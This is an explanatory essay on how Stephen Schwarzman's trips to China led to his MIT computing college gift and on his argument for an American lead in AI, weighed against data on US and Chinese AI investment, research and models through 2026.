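# Stephen Schwarzman's views on US–China competition in artificial intelligence

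## How Schwarzman's trips to China led to the MIT gift

Stephen Schwarzman is an American financier who founded the investment firm Blackstone with Peter Peterson in 1985 and is its chairman and chief executive. Blackstone began with corporate buyouts and moved into property and credit. It manages more than $1.3 trillion in assets, according to Lake (2026) in *Fortune*. Schwarzman is a major Republican donor and informally advised Donald Trump on the economy during Trump's first term. Since 2018 he has argued that the United States must keep its lead in artificial intelligence (AI) while China invests heavily in the technology.

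Two institutions named after Schwarzman bear on that argument. Schwarzman Scholars is a one-year, fully funded master's program in global affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing, meant to teach future leaders about China. According to the program's founding notice, *American Financier Stephen A. Schwarzman Endows International Scholarship Program in China* (2013), he announced it in April 2013 with $100 million of his own money and a campaign to raise $200 million more. The MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing dates from October 2018, and he gave $350 million to found it. Its purpose is to advance computing and AI and connect them with every other subject at the university. Much of what led him to fund the college happened while he was building the program in Beijing.

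### The bus ride with Jack Ma

Schwarzman traces his interest in AI to a 2015 bus ride in Beijing with other business leaders, when he happened to sit next to Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. According to a February 2024 *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Blackstone reproduces on its website, Ma told him that AI would soon change drug development and education and reshape jobs in every industry. Forbes' *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities*, from June 2019, gives a fuller account, in which the two men spent 90 minutes together in Beijing traffic on the way to a meeting. In this account, Ma said AI would be "astonishing" but could also bring "huge unemployment as you replace people with machines".

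Schwarzman told Bloomberg Television in October 2026 that he had had no idea what Ma was talking about, according to *黑石CEO揭秘AI投资转折点* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Two years earlier, he had said that Ma, in the words of Fortune (2024), "gave him a road map" of the technology. Both accounts can be true if he understood Ma later. Ma talked about how powerful the technology would be and what it would do to work. He does not say in any of these versions that China is ahead, or that the United States should worry about it. If Schwarzman remembers the conversation correctly, his concern about jobs came before his concern about China.

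The Tsinghua program may have helped bring about the bus ride, but Schwarzman's ties to China go further back. China's sovereign wealth fund bought shares in Blackstone when the firm went public in 2007, and it invests in Blackstone's funds. Schwarzman also sat on the advisory board of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management before the program existed. In an interview for Philanthropy Roundtable's *Endowing a New “Chinese” Rhodes* (2013), he said that the school had asked him to help attract more foreign students, and that this request led to his gift for the program. Ma has served on the same board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Path to a Better Life* (2019). The program also gave Schwarzman a reason to cultivate Ma. In February 2014, more than a year before the ride, Schwarzman told Fortune (2014) that he was trying to recruit "somebody like Jack Ma" as a mentor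 for students interested in business.

### Rafael Reif and the fundraising trips

The scholarship program played a much clearer part in how Schwarzman met Rafael Reif, then the president of MIT. Schwarzman was seeking out the heads of elite universities to promote his scholarships when he met Reif at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. A Blackstone spokesman told the Yale Daily News that they first met in 2015. The two got on and kept meeting in New York, where Blackstone has its headquarters.

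About a year after the bus ride, at a meeting with Reif about the scholarships, Schwarzman asked why AI had not yet taken off. Reif, an electrical engineer, answered that the theory, which MIT had helped to pioneer, had existed for some time, but computers were only now becoming powerful enough to put it into practice. He expected use of the technology to accelerate quickly.

Schwarzman then saw some of that acceleration for himself. He went to China often in 2017 and 2018 to raise money for the scholarships, and the heads of technology companies he met introduced him to young founders who had grown rich on AI start-ups. He learned of one company that sold used cars and used AI to evaluate its fleet. "I was concerned that the U.S. was falling ...", he later told the *Wall Street Journal*. His worry about China came directly from his work for the Tsinghua program, which was about understanding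 the country. But what he saw was thin evidence that the U.S. was behind, because a donor raising money meets successful people, and the used-car company showed that Chinese firms were using AI, not that Chinese laboratories were ahead in research.

Reif, meanwhile, wanted AI in the curriculum of every department. His faculty were telling him that researchers needed to be "bilingual", meaning expert in their own field and able to use computing in it. Early in 2018 he told Schwarzman that MIT planned to expand its computing program and put more emphasis on AI. Over lunch at Schwarzman's house in St. Tropez, he said he hoped to double the number of MIT faculty with expertise in computing and to hire professors in subjects from biology to business who used AI in their research. Schwarzman decided in June 2018 to support the plan. MIT's board endorsed the new college on October 5, and the university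 announced it later that month.

It is less clear how much of the plan was Schwarzman's. MIT News' *For founders of new college of computing, the human element is paramount* reports that he said at the college's launch that he had encouraged MIT to think bigger after the first discussions. The Yale Daily News, drawing on the *New York Times*, likewise reports that MIT's administrators worked out a concrete plan in response to his suggestions. Inside Philanthropy's *For a University and a Top Billionaire Donor, a Huge Bet* (2018) connected his "urging to go further" with growing unease in universities about the influence of large donors, though it added that nobody had made such a complaint about the MIT gift. His push for size should not be attributed to fear of China, since he did the same at Oxford. He told the vice-chancellor there that her proposal for a humanities center was not ambitious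 enough and sent her away to draw up a better one.

### What the gift paid for

MIT estimated that the college would cost $1 billion. By the day of the announcement, it had $650 million, with $350 million from Schwarzman and $300 million from others, according to MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*. The cost later rose to $1.2 billion, of which Schwarzman's gift covers a little under a third. MIT has since met its original $1 billion target, as Di Mento (2026) notes in *Can a $350 Million Gift Change AI’s Trajectory?*.

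MIT committed to creating 50 new faculty posts, 25 within the college and 25 shared with other departments, which it said would nearly double its academic capability in computing and AI. The college would have its own dean and a new building, and would give MIT's five existing schools a common structure for teaching and research in the field. MIT called this the most significant change to its structure since the early 1950s, when it set up its schools of management and of humanities and social sciences.

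The plan for the college included ethics and policy from the start. It called for new courses connecting computer science with other disciplines, graduate fellowships in ethics and AI, seed grants for faculty, and forums where people from government, business, universities and the press would discuss the likely effects of AI. When Axios asked, in *MIT is investing $1 billion into AI research* (2018), whether ethics might become required for students, MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, said only that it would "make a lot of sense" for the college to focus strongly on ethics.

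### Ethics, jobs or competition with China

Press accounts of why Schwarzman gave the money differ in emphasis. The *New York Times* report of October 2018, as relayed by the Yale Daily News, described him as fascinated by the promise of AI and by the ethical problems its spread would raise. Eight months later, *Forbes* quoted him asking Reif, "How does the U.S. get more competitive?" By 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* was presenting the fear of falling behind as his main motive. Read in order, the three accounts could suggest that the purpose of the gift shifted from ethics to national power as rivalry with China sharpened.

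Schwarzman publicly cited competition as a reason for the gift in the week it was announced, rather than adding it later. He told the *New York Times* in 2018 that one inspiration was that the United States was "lagging" behind China in AI investment, a remark that Axios highlighted on October 18. His statement in MIT's announcement also begins with the need to "remain competitive globally" before it turns to the workers whom AI might harm.

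Schwarzman continued to cite other motives after he began to speak of competition. At the launch in early 2019, he said he had wanted to strengthen American competitiveness, "really punching it up" as MIT News quoted him, and in the same conversation he asked for attention to "the people who get dislocated" by technology. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman Dances to AI Beat After $350 Million Gift to MIT*, covering the same event, mentions his interest in keeping the country competitive and his worry that Americans who expect to do worse than their parents could destabilize its politics. Even in Forbes, he recalls raising "the risk element" with Reif along with the shortage of American investment.

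Much of the variation in his reasons depends on the occasion. *Forbes* was writing about his $188 million gift to Oxford, part of which would pay for an institute for AI ethics. After that gift, he could divide his reasons between two donations. Asked about the ethical implications of AI in September 2019, he told Fortune (2019) that they were why he had given to both MIT and Oxford, but he described one of the gifts as being about technological innovation. The *Wall Street Journal* profile similarly attributes the MIT gift to the American lag and the Oxford gift to ethics. In 2026, Schwarzman also presented the bus ride as the origin of Blackstone's investments in AI, which came well afterwards. *馬雲11年前巴士上一席話 啟發黑石創辦人押注AI 斥百億美元布局數據中心* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet 星島頭條, describes the firm's $10 billion purchase of a data center company, which took place in 2021, three years after the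 MIT gift.

All of these accounts rest on what Schwarzman, Reif and their spokesmen said after the decision became public, but they can be checked against what Schwarzman did. In 2013 Yale, his alma mater, offered him the chance to support scientific research on its West Campus, and he declined. Five years later he gave MIT more than three times what he had given the Tsinghua program. Amy Stursberg, his closest adviser on philanthropy, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she would not have believed a prediction of the gift five years earlier. His conversations with Ma and Reif and his trips in 2017 and 2018 are the obvious candidates for what changed his mind about funding science.

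The comparison with Oxford suggests that competition with China mattered more to the MIT gift than the ethics of AI did. When Schwarzman wanted to fund AI ethics in its own right, he chose a British university for its philosophy department. At MIT he paid mainly for computing faculty. He reasoned that if MIT became the first university to build AI into everything it did, its American rivals would have to respond. He also hoped for a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 that would move the federal government to pay for research. These hopes make little sense unless he wanted to raise the capacity of the whole country. However, Reif wanted those faculty posts anyway, so the shape of the college reflects MIT's priorities as well as Schwarzman's.

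Competition with China was probably the main reason for the size of the gift and the choice of an American university, while his concern about ethics and jobs influenced what he wanted the college to teach. He treated the two concerns as compatible. He told Forbes that displaced workers would mean lower tax revenues, higher social costs and changed voting patterns, and could eventually "endanger the underpinnings of liberal democracies". On that view, a country that handled job losses badly would be weaker no matter how good its AI was.

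## What Schwarzman means by an American lead in AI

Schwarzman has said he wants the United States to be "competitive" in AI, to be "the lead player", to have "a leading voice" and not to be "second". These aims differ, because a country can be competitive without being first, and it can have a leading voice in negotiations over rules without having the best technology. He has not said how he would measure a lead, such as by the quality of a country's AI systems or the number of its researchers, so its meaning depends on the reasons he gives for wanting it.

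### Statements from 2018 to 2020

In the October 2018 announcement by MIT News, Schwarzman said the new college would help America "continue to lead on computing and AI throughout the 21st century". He hoped it would also be a "clarion call" to the government to invest heavily, so that the country would have a leading voice in how the technology developed. "Continue to lead" implies that the United States was already ahead, yet in the same week he told the *New York Times* that it was lagging in investment. The two remarks are consistent if he believed that low spending put an existing lead at risk.

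Schwarzman (2019) made a longer case in *Can we make artificial intelligence ethical?*, a *Washington Post* op-ed published on January 23, 2019. He compared AI to the printing press and the internet and concluded that the United States "must remain the lead player". He wrote that "many countries" were investing heavily but did not name China. Much of the article concerns bias, privacy and jobs, including those of the 3.5 million or more people who drive, own or operate trucks. He asked the federal government for more research money and more coordination, and cited the Human Genome Project and the early internet as models.

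He was blunter the following month, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy, "This is something where you do not want to be second." The article, dated February 12, also reported his fear that "bad actors" might master the new technologies first. At the college's launch on February 28, he named China. He had seen Chinese investment in AI intensify on his trips there and, as MIT News paraphrased him, wanted the United States to be "also on the leading edge", a phrase that allows for a rival being there too.

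In an undated interview with the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, Schwarzman called for a "coordinated national effort" by government, business and research universities. He said Americans could shape the effects of the new technologies only if they were leaders in both "their development and ethical introduction", and he again did not mention China. The interview probably comes from the same period, because one answer repeats his sentence from the MIT announcement almost word for word.

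Schwarzman spoke most openly about rivalry in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Stephen Schwarzman*, which Fridman, an AI researcher, recorded shortly before the pandemic and released in May 2020. Schwarzman described a "global race" in AI, quantum computing and other technologies. He said the coming leap would happen "with or without us", and he wanted a national mobilization like the one that put Americans on the moon. He said members of Congress understood the need when he talked to them individually, but partisan hostility and trillion-dollar deficits stood in the way. He also expected the MIT college to be "great for the world", which suggests he did not think one country's gain had to be another's loss.

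### What he has said since

In 2022, Schwarzman worked behind the scenes to help pass the Chips and Science Act, according to The Wall Street Journal. His interest was in its funding for fields such as AI and quantum computing, and in the more than $80 billion it authorized for the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much university research.

Since then he appears to have said less about China as a rival. He told the *Journal* in February 2024 that he had worried about the United States falling behind, but he was explaining a decision from 2018. At a conference for community bankers in October 2025, he called the United States "the locus in the developed world of this technology". According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Community Bank Conference* (2025), he said that AI spending set the American economy apart from other economies, "except maybe for China".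 He sounded pleased with the American position and treated China as a possible second center of investment.

Two articles from 2026 do mention competition, but in Schwarzman's older words or a reporter's. *Blackstone mogul warned of ‘urgent need’ for AI preparedness* (Lake, 2026) covered his plan to build one of the ten largest philanthropic foundations, with a focus on AI and education. It quotes the phrase "global competitiveness" from the letter he wrote on joining the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, which he had signed before Fridman released the podcast. In an article that MIT's careers office reposted in July 2026, Di Mento wrote that he had feared "Chinese dominance" at the time of the gift. He himself spoke to her about danger, saying "we can't just let things happen".

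According to 金融界's report of his October 2026 interview with Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg Television, Schwarzman made no argument about rivalry with China. He talked about investment, the slow payoff of new technologies and the loss of the political center in the United States. 星島頭條 adds that he saw the electricity shortage as a business opportunity and accepted that some early investors in AI infrastructure would not last. A Chinese-language outlet might leave out remarks about rivalry, so their absence is weak evidence on its own. Taken with the talk to the bankers, though, it suggests that he has moved to other themes without withdrawing the earlier argument.

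His financial interests have changed too. Blackstone now has about $200 billion in data centers and owns shares in AI laboratories including OpenAI, so it profits when Americans spend more on AI. It made its large data center purchase in 2021, so self-interest is a weaker explanation for his statements in 2018 and 2019 than it would be for the same statements today.

### The argument in four premises

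Schwarzman has never set out his case step by step. Put together from these statements, it has four parts, and he draws the last from the other three:

1. AI will remake the economy.
2. The country that leads in AI gains prosperity, security and a say in the rules.
3. China is investing heavily in AI, and the United States has lagged.
4. American universities and the federal government must therefore spend more.

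He bases the first premise mainly on what he sees as an investor. He told the bankers that construction and equipment for AI had added capital spending equal to about 1 percent of GDP, none of which had existed two years earlier. That figure shows how much companies are investing in AI, but it does not show that businesses using AI have become more productive, because building a data center adds to GDP even if no one later makes good use of it.

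Some economists expected much less. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably affect by the savings on each task. The disagreement is largely about how much work AI can do. He used studies of early chatbots and similar tools, and newer systems can do far longer and harder tasks, so his estimate is no longer an upper limit. Schwarzman's premise looks broadly sound.

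The timing of AI's benefits is less certain, and it affects the case for a lead. In the Bloomberg interview, Schwarzman compared AI to electric light. He said Edison's bulb was of little use without a power grid, which took about 40 years to build, and that nobody building the grid had radio or television in mind. He offered the comparison to reassure people who think investors are spending too much. But if AI's benefits also take decades to arrive, a country that starts a year or two behind has time to catch up.

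The second premise combines three benefits that need not occur together. Schwarzman mentions prosperity most, but his own example weakens the premise. He told the bankers that AI would eventually train robots well enough for rich countries to make goods at home as cheaply as elsewhere, "assuming you can have enough money to buy that technology". On that account, the gains go to the countries that buy and use the robots, wherever they were invented. The inventing country earns profits on sales, which may be large, but the factories are in whichever countries use the robots.

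Security is a better reason to want a lead, because military advantage is relative to a rival. Beltran (2024) reported that Schwarzman, at a conference in Miami in February 2024, pointed to drones in Ukraine and imagined a "sci-fi war of machines". However, the danger he described at greatest length was that AI would make criminals cleverer and could reach rogue states. An American lead over China would not remove that danger, because criminals do not need the most advanced systems.

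Some Americans share Schwarzman's concern that the leader in AI will write the rules. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes the Chinese government's goal of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030 and the fear that its Belt and Road Initiative, a program of infrastructure projects abroad, will let Beijing set technical standards for the world. That influence would come from building other countries' networks rather than from having the best laboratories. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 even though American and Chinese companies made the leading systems, and foreign companies must obey it if they want European customers. A technical lead probably helps a country shape the rules, but a large market or a large export program can too.

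### Superintelligence, export controls and speed

Schwarzman expects something like superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but he did not say that the United States must build it first. Some people who want an American lead do say this, though his argument does not require it. He told the bankers that human geniuses have IQs of 180 to 200 and that, according to most experts, AI would have "the intelligence of 12,000" within five or six years. Twenty months earlier, in Miami, he had predicted the same number within three to four years. An IQ test ranks people against one another, so a score of 12,000 has no clear meaning, but he evidently has a huge leap in mind. He drew conclusions from it about medicine, schools and factories, and called it "worthy of some thought". The closest he came to saying that America had to get there first was a remark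 about not wanting to be second, which he made when discussing federal support for research.

Schwarzman has not argued in these statements for keeping AI technology from China, for instance by banning exports of advanced chips. He said on the podcast that he saw a "need to have control of these types of technologies", but he meant control over how societies introduce them, to avoid another "mess" like the one he blamed on social media. He was clearest on the subject in the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*. In *Amid tech change, world must maximize AI's benefits, minimize its risks*, Schwarzman (2020) called it "worrisome" that people saw AI as a zero-sum game among nations, and he wanted countries to share their best practices. His business and his scholarship program in China gave him reason to be agreeable in that newspaper.

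Schwarzman helped pass the Chips and Science Act, which bars chipmakers that accept its subsidies from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. But the *Journal* connects his efforts with the law's research money and reports no view of his on the restriction, so his support for the law is poor evidence that he wants to deny China technology.

Schwarzman has rejected the idea that safety should give way to speed. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that AI "needs to be explored and developed before the technologies themselves just get introduced". In the podcast, he worried that AI could disrupt work much faster than the industrial revolution did. He has not said what the United States should do if introducing AI carefully lets China move ahead.

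### Why he makes ethics a condition of the lead

He may have left that question open because he thinks the country would lose its lead if it neglected ethics. In the podcast, he said that a harmful use of AI causes alarm and the story goes viral, perhaps in a distorted form. The public then turns against the technology, and regulators shut down research that was "perfectly fine". Once society becomes hostile, he said, "you've sort of lost the game". He wanted MIT to bring together universities, companies, governments and the press to prevent this. He included the press because he thought informed reporters would be less likely to overreact.

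Schwarzman cited the internet as a warning. He recalled that at the launch of the college, scientists who had helped invent the internet stood up one after another and said they thought they had made a mistake. They had wanted to connect people and spread knowledge, and had not foreseen social media. Schwarzman said it would be "unforgivable" to make such a mistake twice.

Events have partly supported his prediction. Di Mento cites a Pew Research Center study in which nearly 60 percent of Americans said that AI poses a high risk to society. Opposition to large data centers has also delayed some of Blackstone's projects, according to 金融界. Opponents' concerns include electricity use, lost jobs and the possibility that AI could escape human control. Ethics courses for engineers might help with the concern about control, but they can do little about electricity use and only somewhat more about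 jobs.

Fear of a backlash gives a company a reason to avoid harms that people notice, but not those that stay hidden. Schwarzman also gives moral reasons, which would hold even if nobody protested. In the MIT announcement, he said that AI, if left unchecked, "could ultimately hurt more people" than it helps, and that all Americans should share in its development. But when he explains what ethics has to do with leadership, his argument is about public confidence.

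This link may apply more to the United States than to China. Schwarzman told Fridman that China's top leaders can change education simply by deciding to, whereas in the United States power over education is spread across thousands of school districts. If public anger can stop an AI project more easily in a democracy, then the United States needs public trust more than China does. Schwarzman did not draw this conclusion, but it would explain why he so often calls for ethics when he calls for competitiveness.

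### Being first or spreading the technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that being first with a technology makes a country powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examined technologies that improve many industries at once, such as electricity and computers. He explains who benefits mainly by diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Diffusion takes decades and depends on a wide supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their own industries, which a few brilliant laboratories cannot provide.

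Ding uses historical cases to distinguish excelling in new industries from spreading technology throughout an economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it did not. Ding attributes this to America's greater success in spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

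If Ding is right, Schwarzman's second premise is wrong as stated, because national power depends on how widely a country uses AI and only indirectly on whether it was first. The Chinese used-car company that impressed Schwarzman fits this view, because it applied AI in an ordinary business.

The best defense of Schwarzman's view is the college itself. MIT promised to teach students "in every discipline" to use AI, and it planned to share half of the new faculty posts with other departments. A biologist or an economist who learns to work with AI at MIT carries it into another field, as Ding's theory requires. Schwarzman similarly argued in the *Washington Post* that training young people from all disciplines would help to guarantee American leadership. He also encourages diffusion as an investor. In July 2023 he told the chief executives of Blackstone's companies to make understanding AI a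 top priority, and Blackstone has since helped to found Ode, a consulting firm that brings AI into those companies.

But MIT is one highly selective university, and Ding's argument is about how many engineers a country trains. The college would change the wider economy only if many other universities copied it, as Schwarzman expected them to. If the richest universities compete for professors, however, they could leave fewer teachers for less selective colleges, which train most of the country's engineers.

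Schwarzman came closest to Ding's position when he talked about schools. A senior Chinese official had told him that every child in China would learn computer science. Schwarzman said he did not know the figure for American children but guessed that 5 percent or fewer had any exposure to the subject, and he said the country was "handicapping" itself. Fixing that would require teachers in ordinary schools, which the MIT gift does not pay for.

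## Whether the United States was falling behind, and whether money was the remedy

Schwarzman told Forbes in 2019 that the United States was falling behind "just because we haven't invested enough money compared to China". Figures from the time support parts of his claim that the country was losing its position in AI, but they give much less support to his claim that low spending was the reason.

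### Government and private money in 2018

A claim that China would spend $70 billion a year on AI by 2020 circulated widely in Washington at the time. MIT Technology Review traced the figure to a 2018 speech by a US Air Force general and called its origin a mystery. The general spoke in July, a month after Schwarzman had decided to support the MIT plan, so the speech did not prompt the gift.

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, made a more careful estimate for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They started from the Chinese finance ministry's totals for research and development and estimated the share that went to AI. They put AI's share of basic research at 1 to 3 percent by searching the grants of China's main science foundation for AI terms and checking the result against the foundation's own figures. They put its share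 of applied research at 3 to 10 percent, using project descriptions from a large national program. After adding a much rougher allowance for military work, they concluded that the Chinese government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and at most about $10 billion.

The United States planned spending of the same order of magnitude for fiscal year 2020, with nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies and $4 billion for the Defense Department. The defense figure had been about $1.4 billion a year earlier, so China may well have been spending more when Schwarzman made his decision. Acharya and Arnold's estimate of Chinese spending is too rough to settle that, and they asked readers to rely only on its order of magnitude. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research center, judged that nobody could credibly estimate China's total government spending on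 non-defense AI research.

Private investment in AI was closer to even than Schwarzman's remark suggests. In *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) found that American AI start-ups raised $16.9 billion from venture capital and private equity in 2017 and 2018 combined, against $13.5 billion for Chinese ones. Chinese start-ups raised more in 2017 but not in 2016 or 2018. Schwarzman was meeting young Chinese founders in 2017 and 2018, so his trips overlapped with the year China was ahead.

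Other counts favored China. *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a Belfer Center paper by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also put China slightly ahead in venture capital for 2018. Neither count shows the United States far behind.

### Papers, researchers and use by businesses

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a study for the nonprofit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Cady and Etzioni ranked each year's AI papers by citations and counted how many of the most-cited ones came from each country. Across their study and the work of Castro and colleagues, whether the United States or China ranked ahead depended on the measure.

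| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2017 | 10,287 | 15,199 | Castro and colleagues |
| Citation impact of papers, 2016 (world average = 1) | 1.8 | 0.9 | Castro and colleagues |
| Share of the most-cited 10 percent of papers, 2018 | 29% | 26.5% | Cady and Etzioni |
| AI researchers, 2017 | 28,536 | 18,232 | Castro and colleagues |
| Leading researchers, by conference papers, 2018 | 10,295 | 2,525 | Castro and colleagues |
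| Firms adopting AI, 2018 | 22% | 32% | Castro and colleagues |

Schwarzman was right about the number of papers and about business use, which he had seen at the used-car company, but wrong about researchers and the quality of the average paper. Castro and colleagues combined 30 measures into a score out of 100 and gave the United States 44.2 points and China 32.3. They chose the weights themselves, so the exact margin means little.

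The United States was still ahead of China in AI, but its lead was shrinking. Cady and Etzioni extrapolated from the previous five years and predicted that China would match the United States in the most-cited 10 percent of papers in 2020 and in the top 1 percent in 2025. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2021), an update of the earlier comparison, still found a substantial American lead but expected China to close the gap eventually unless American policy changed. China had passed the United States in the number of AI papers in 2006, eleven years before its government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, so its rise in research was not a response to a sudden burst of state money.

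Reif described the two countries in much the same way at the college's launch. According to MIT News, he said China was very strong in certain applied areas, while the United States had unrivaled strengths in education and research. "Let's just invest in ourselves and see what happens," he said. He thought the college was likely to succeed because it would build on something Americans already did well, so his case for spending did not depend on the country being behind.

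Allison and Schmidt, who thought China was on course to overtake the United States, accepted part of this. Their best evidence came from applications. Tencent's payment service had 900 million users in China, while Apple's had 22 million in the United States, and Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 facial recognition contest. But they wrote that China would have the advantage if the next decade mainly involved applying existing AI, and that the United States would have it if there were new breakthroughs. The decade did bring a breakthrough in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and American companies were the first to turn them into popular products.

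### His guess about schoolchildren

Schwarzman made his clearest numerical comparison on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he guessed that 5 percent or fewer of American children had any exposure to computer science, compared with a planned 100 percent in China.

Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science teaching, and two partner groups survey American schools every year. In 2019, they found that 45 percent of high schools offered computer science, according to Kronk's *Just 45% of U.S. High Schools Offer Computer Science Education* (2019). *Computer science claims slight victory in high schools* (eSchool News, 2021) put the share at 35 percent in 2018 and 51 percent in 2021. If exposure means going to a school that offers the subject, Schwarzman's guess was too low by a factor of about nine.

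But many students at those schools never take the course. Later editions of the survey found that about 5 or 6 percent of high school students were enrolled in a basic computer science course in a given year. Over four years, that would come to 20 to 24 percent if no student took it twice. His guess was therefore about right for a single year, but only about a quarter of the share for all four years.

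China's education ministry later made information technology a separate compulsory subject for third to eighth grade in its 2022 curriculum. That partly confirms what the Chinese official had told Schwarzman, though it does not show how well schools teach the subject.

The difference is smaller among university graduates. Allison and Schmidt counted 185,000 new computer scientists a year in China and 65,000 in the United States, and presented this as a Chinese strength. But China has more than four times as many people, so the United States was producing about 50 percent more per person. China's larger total still matters if national power depends on how many engineers can spread a technology through the economy.

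### The comparison in 2026

American companies now raise far more money than Chinese ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. The ratio was about 23 to 1, up from about 1.25 to 1 based on Castro and colleagues' figures for 2017 and 2018.

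These totals leave out some Chinese spending. They count investors' funding of companies, so they exclude what large firms such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue. They also exclude state investment funds known as guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding that sum to China's private investment since 2013 gives about $316 billion, less than half the American private total of $757 billion. The periods do not match exactly, but the United States would remain well ahead.

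The gap in performance shrank even as the gap in private funding grew. Stanford HAI compares AI models using Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the best American model. In March 2026, the American lead was 39 points, or 2.7 percent. Arena's scale is like the one used for chess ratings, and a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

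Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's summary of the findings, wrote that China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead". That somewhat overstates China's progress, because Arena measures which answers people like, and companies can tune their models to do well on it. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind, so the United States still leads, but by a margin that a competitor can close quickly.

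Research has moved in China's favor, as Cady and Etzioni predicted. Stanford HAI reports that China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, and that its share of the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. American organizations produced 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese organizations produced 30. The pattern Reif described has partly reversed, because China now leads in much of the research while the United States is strongest in building commercial models. China has kept its strength in factories, where it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

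With 23 times as much private investment as China, the United States should be much further ahead if money decided who led. This is not conclusive, because the United States might have lost its lead without that money. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with Schwarzman's view that the country was falling behind "just because" it had spent too little.

### What followed the gift

Schwarzman's remedy was to fund one university and hope that others would follow. Schmidt has said that the gift set off an arms race among universities, but it probably sped up a trend that was already under way. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) lists other large gifts from the period of the MIT gift, including $34 million that an Nvidia executive gave to the Milwaukee School of Engineering in 2017.

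Results at MIT took time. The college's new building was due to open at the end of April 2024, five and a half years after the announcement, according to the *Wall Street Journal* profile on Blackstone's website. By July 2026 MIT had also created new interdisciplinary programs, as Di Mento reported. The 50 planned faculty posts would add fewer than two people for every thousand AI researchers the country had in 2017, so their effect depends mainly on the students these professors teach. A student who began a doctorate in 2020 would have finished only recently.

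The federal government could provide much more money than any donor, and Schwarzman worked for the Chips and Science Act of 2022 to try to get it. But the act's authorization of at least $80 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years was only a target, and Congress has to provide the money in each year's budget. For 2024, the act authorized about $15.6 billion for the foundation, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, less than in 2023. The gap between the authorized and appropriated amounts was more than 18 times Schwarzman's gift to MIT.

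Schwarzman had predicted on the podcast that the money would be hard to find. Enough members of Congress were willing to vote for a larger science budget in principle, but too few were willing to fund it afterwards. He lobbied in private, so it is unclear how much his lobbying contributed to the act.

### Whether universities were the right place for the money

Companies have since taken over building leading models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy connects this to cost. OpenAI spent $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020, and by one estimate Google spent $191 million to train Gemini a few years later. Schwarzman's $350 million would have paid for 76 training runs at GPT-3's cost, but fewer than two at Gemini's.

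This was harder to see in 2018, when AI research was still cheap enough for universities to compete. The gift was also large relative to government spending, equal to more than a third of what civilian agencies planned to spend on AI research in 2020. But if he wanted American laboratories to have the best models, investors ended up doing far more to achieve that than donors or the government. Stanford HAI puts all American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 at $20.4 billion, about a fourteenth of private investment in 2025 alone.

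The best reply is that companies need people whom universities have trained. In the comparison by Castro and colleagues, American universities had educated 44 percent of top AI researchers and Chinese universities 11 percent. A college that trains more such people helps every company that hires them, even if it never builds a leading model itself. But companies pay far more than universities do, and if they hire away the professors, there will be fewer people to teach the next group of students.

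American universities also train people for other countries. Allison and Schmidt wrote that, of every ten people completing a computer science doctorate in the United States, three were American and two were Chinese, and that the share of Chinese students abroad who returned home had risen from one in twenty to four in five over three decades. That share covers students in every subject, and people with AI doctorates may be more likely to stay because American companies want to hire them. Research crosses borders even more easily. Castro and colleagues noted that scientists everywhere learn quickly from advances made abroad because so much AI research is open.

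This weakens the gift as a way of staying ahead of China, though it doesn't make the gift a bad one, since Schwarzman also hoped it would be good for the world. This also makes the United States' ability to attract and keep researchers more important. Castro and colleagues recommended making it easier for foreign AI specialists to immigrate and increasing support for research. Cady and Etzioni warned in the same year that American obstacles to recruiting foreign students would help China.

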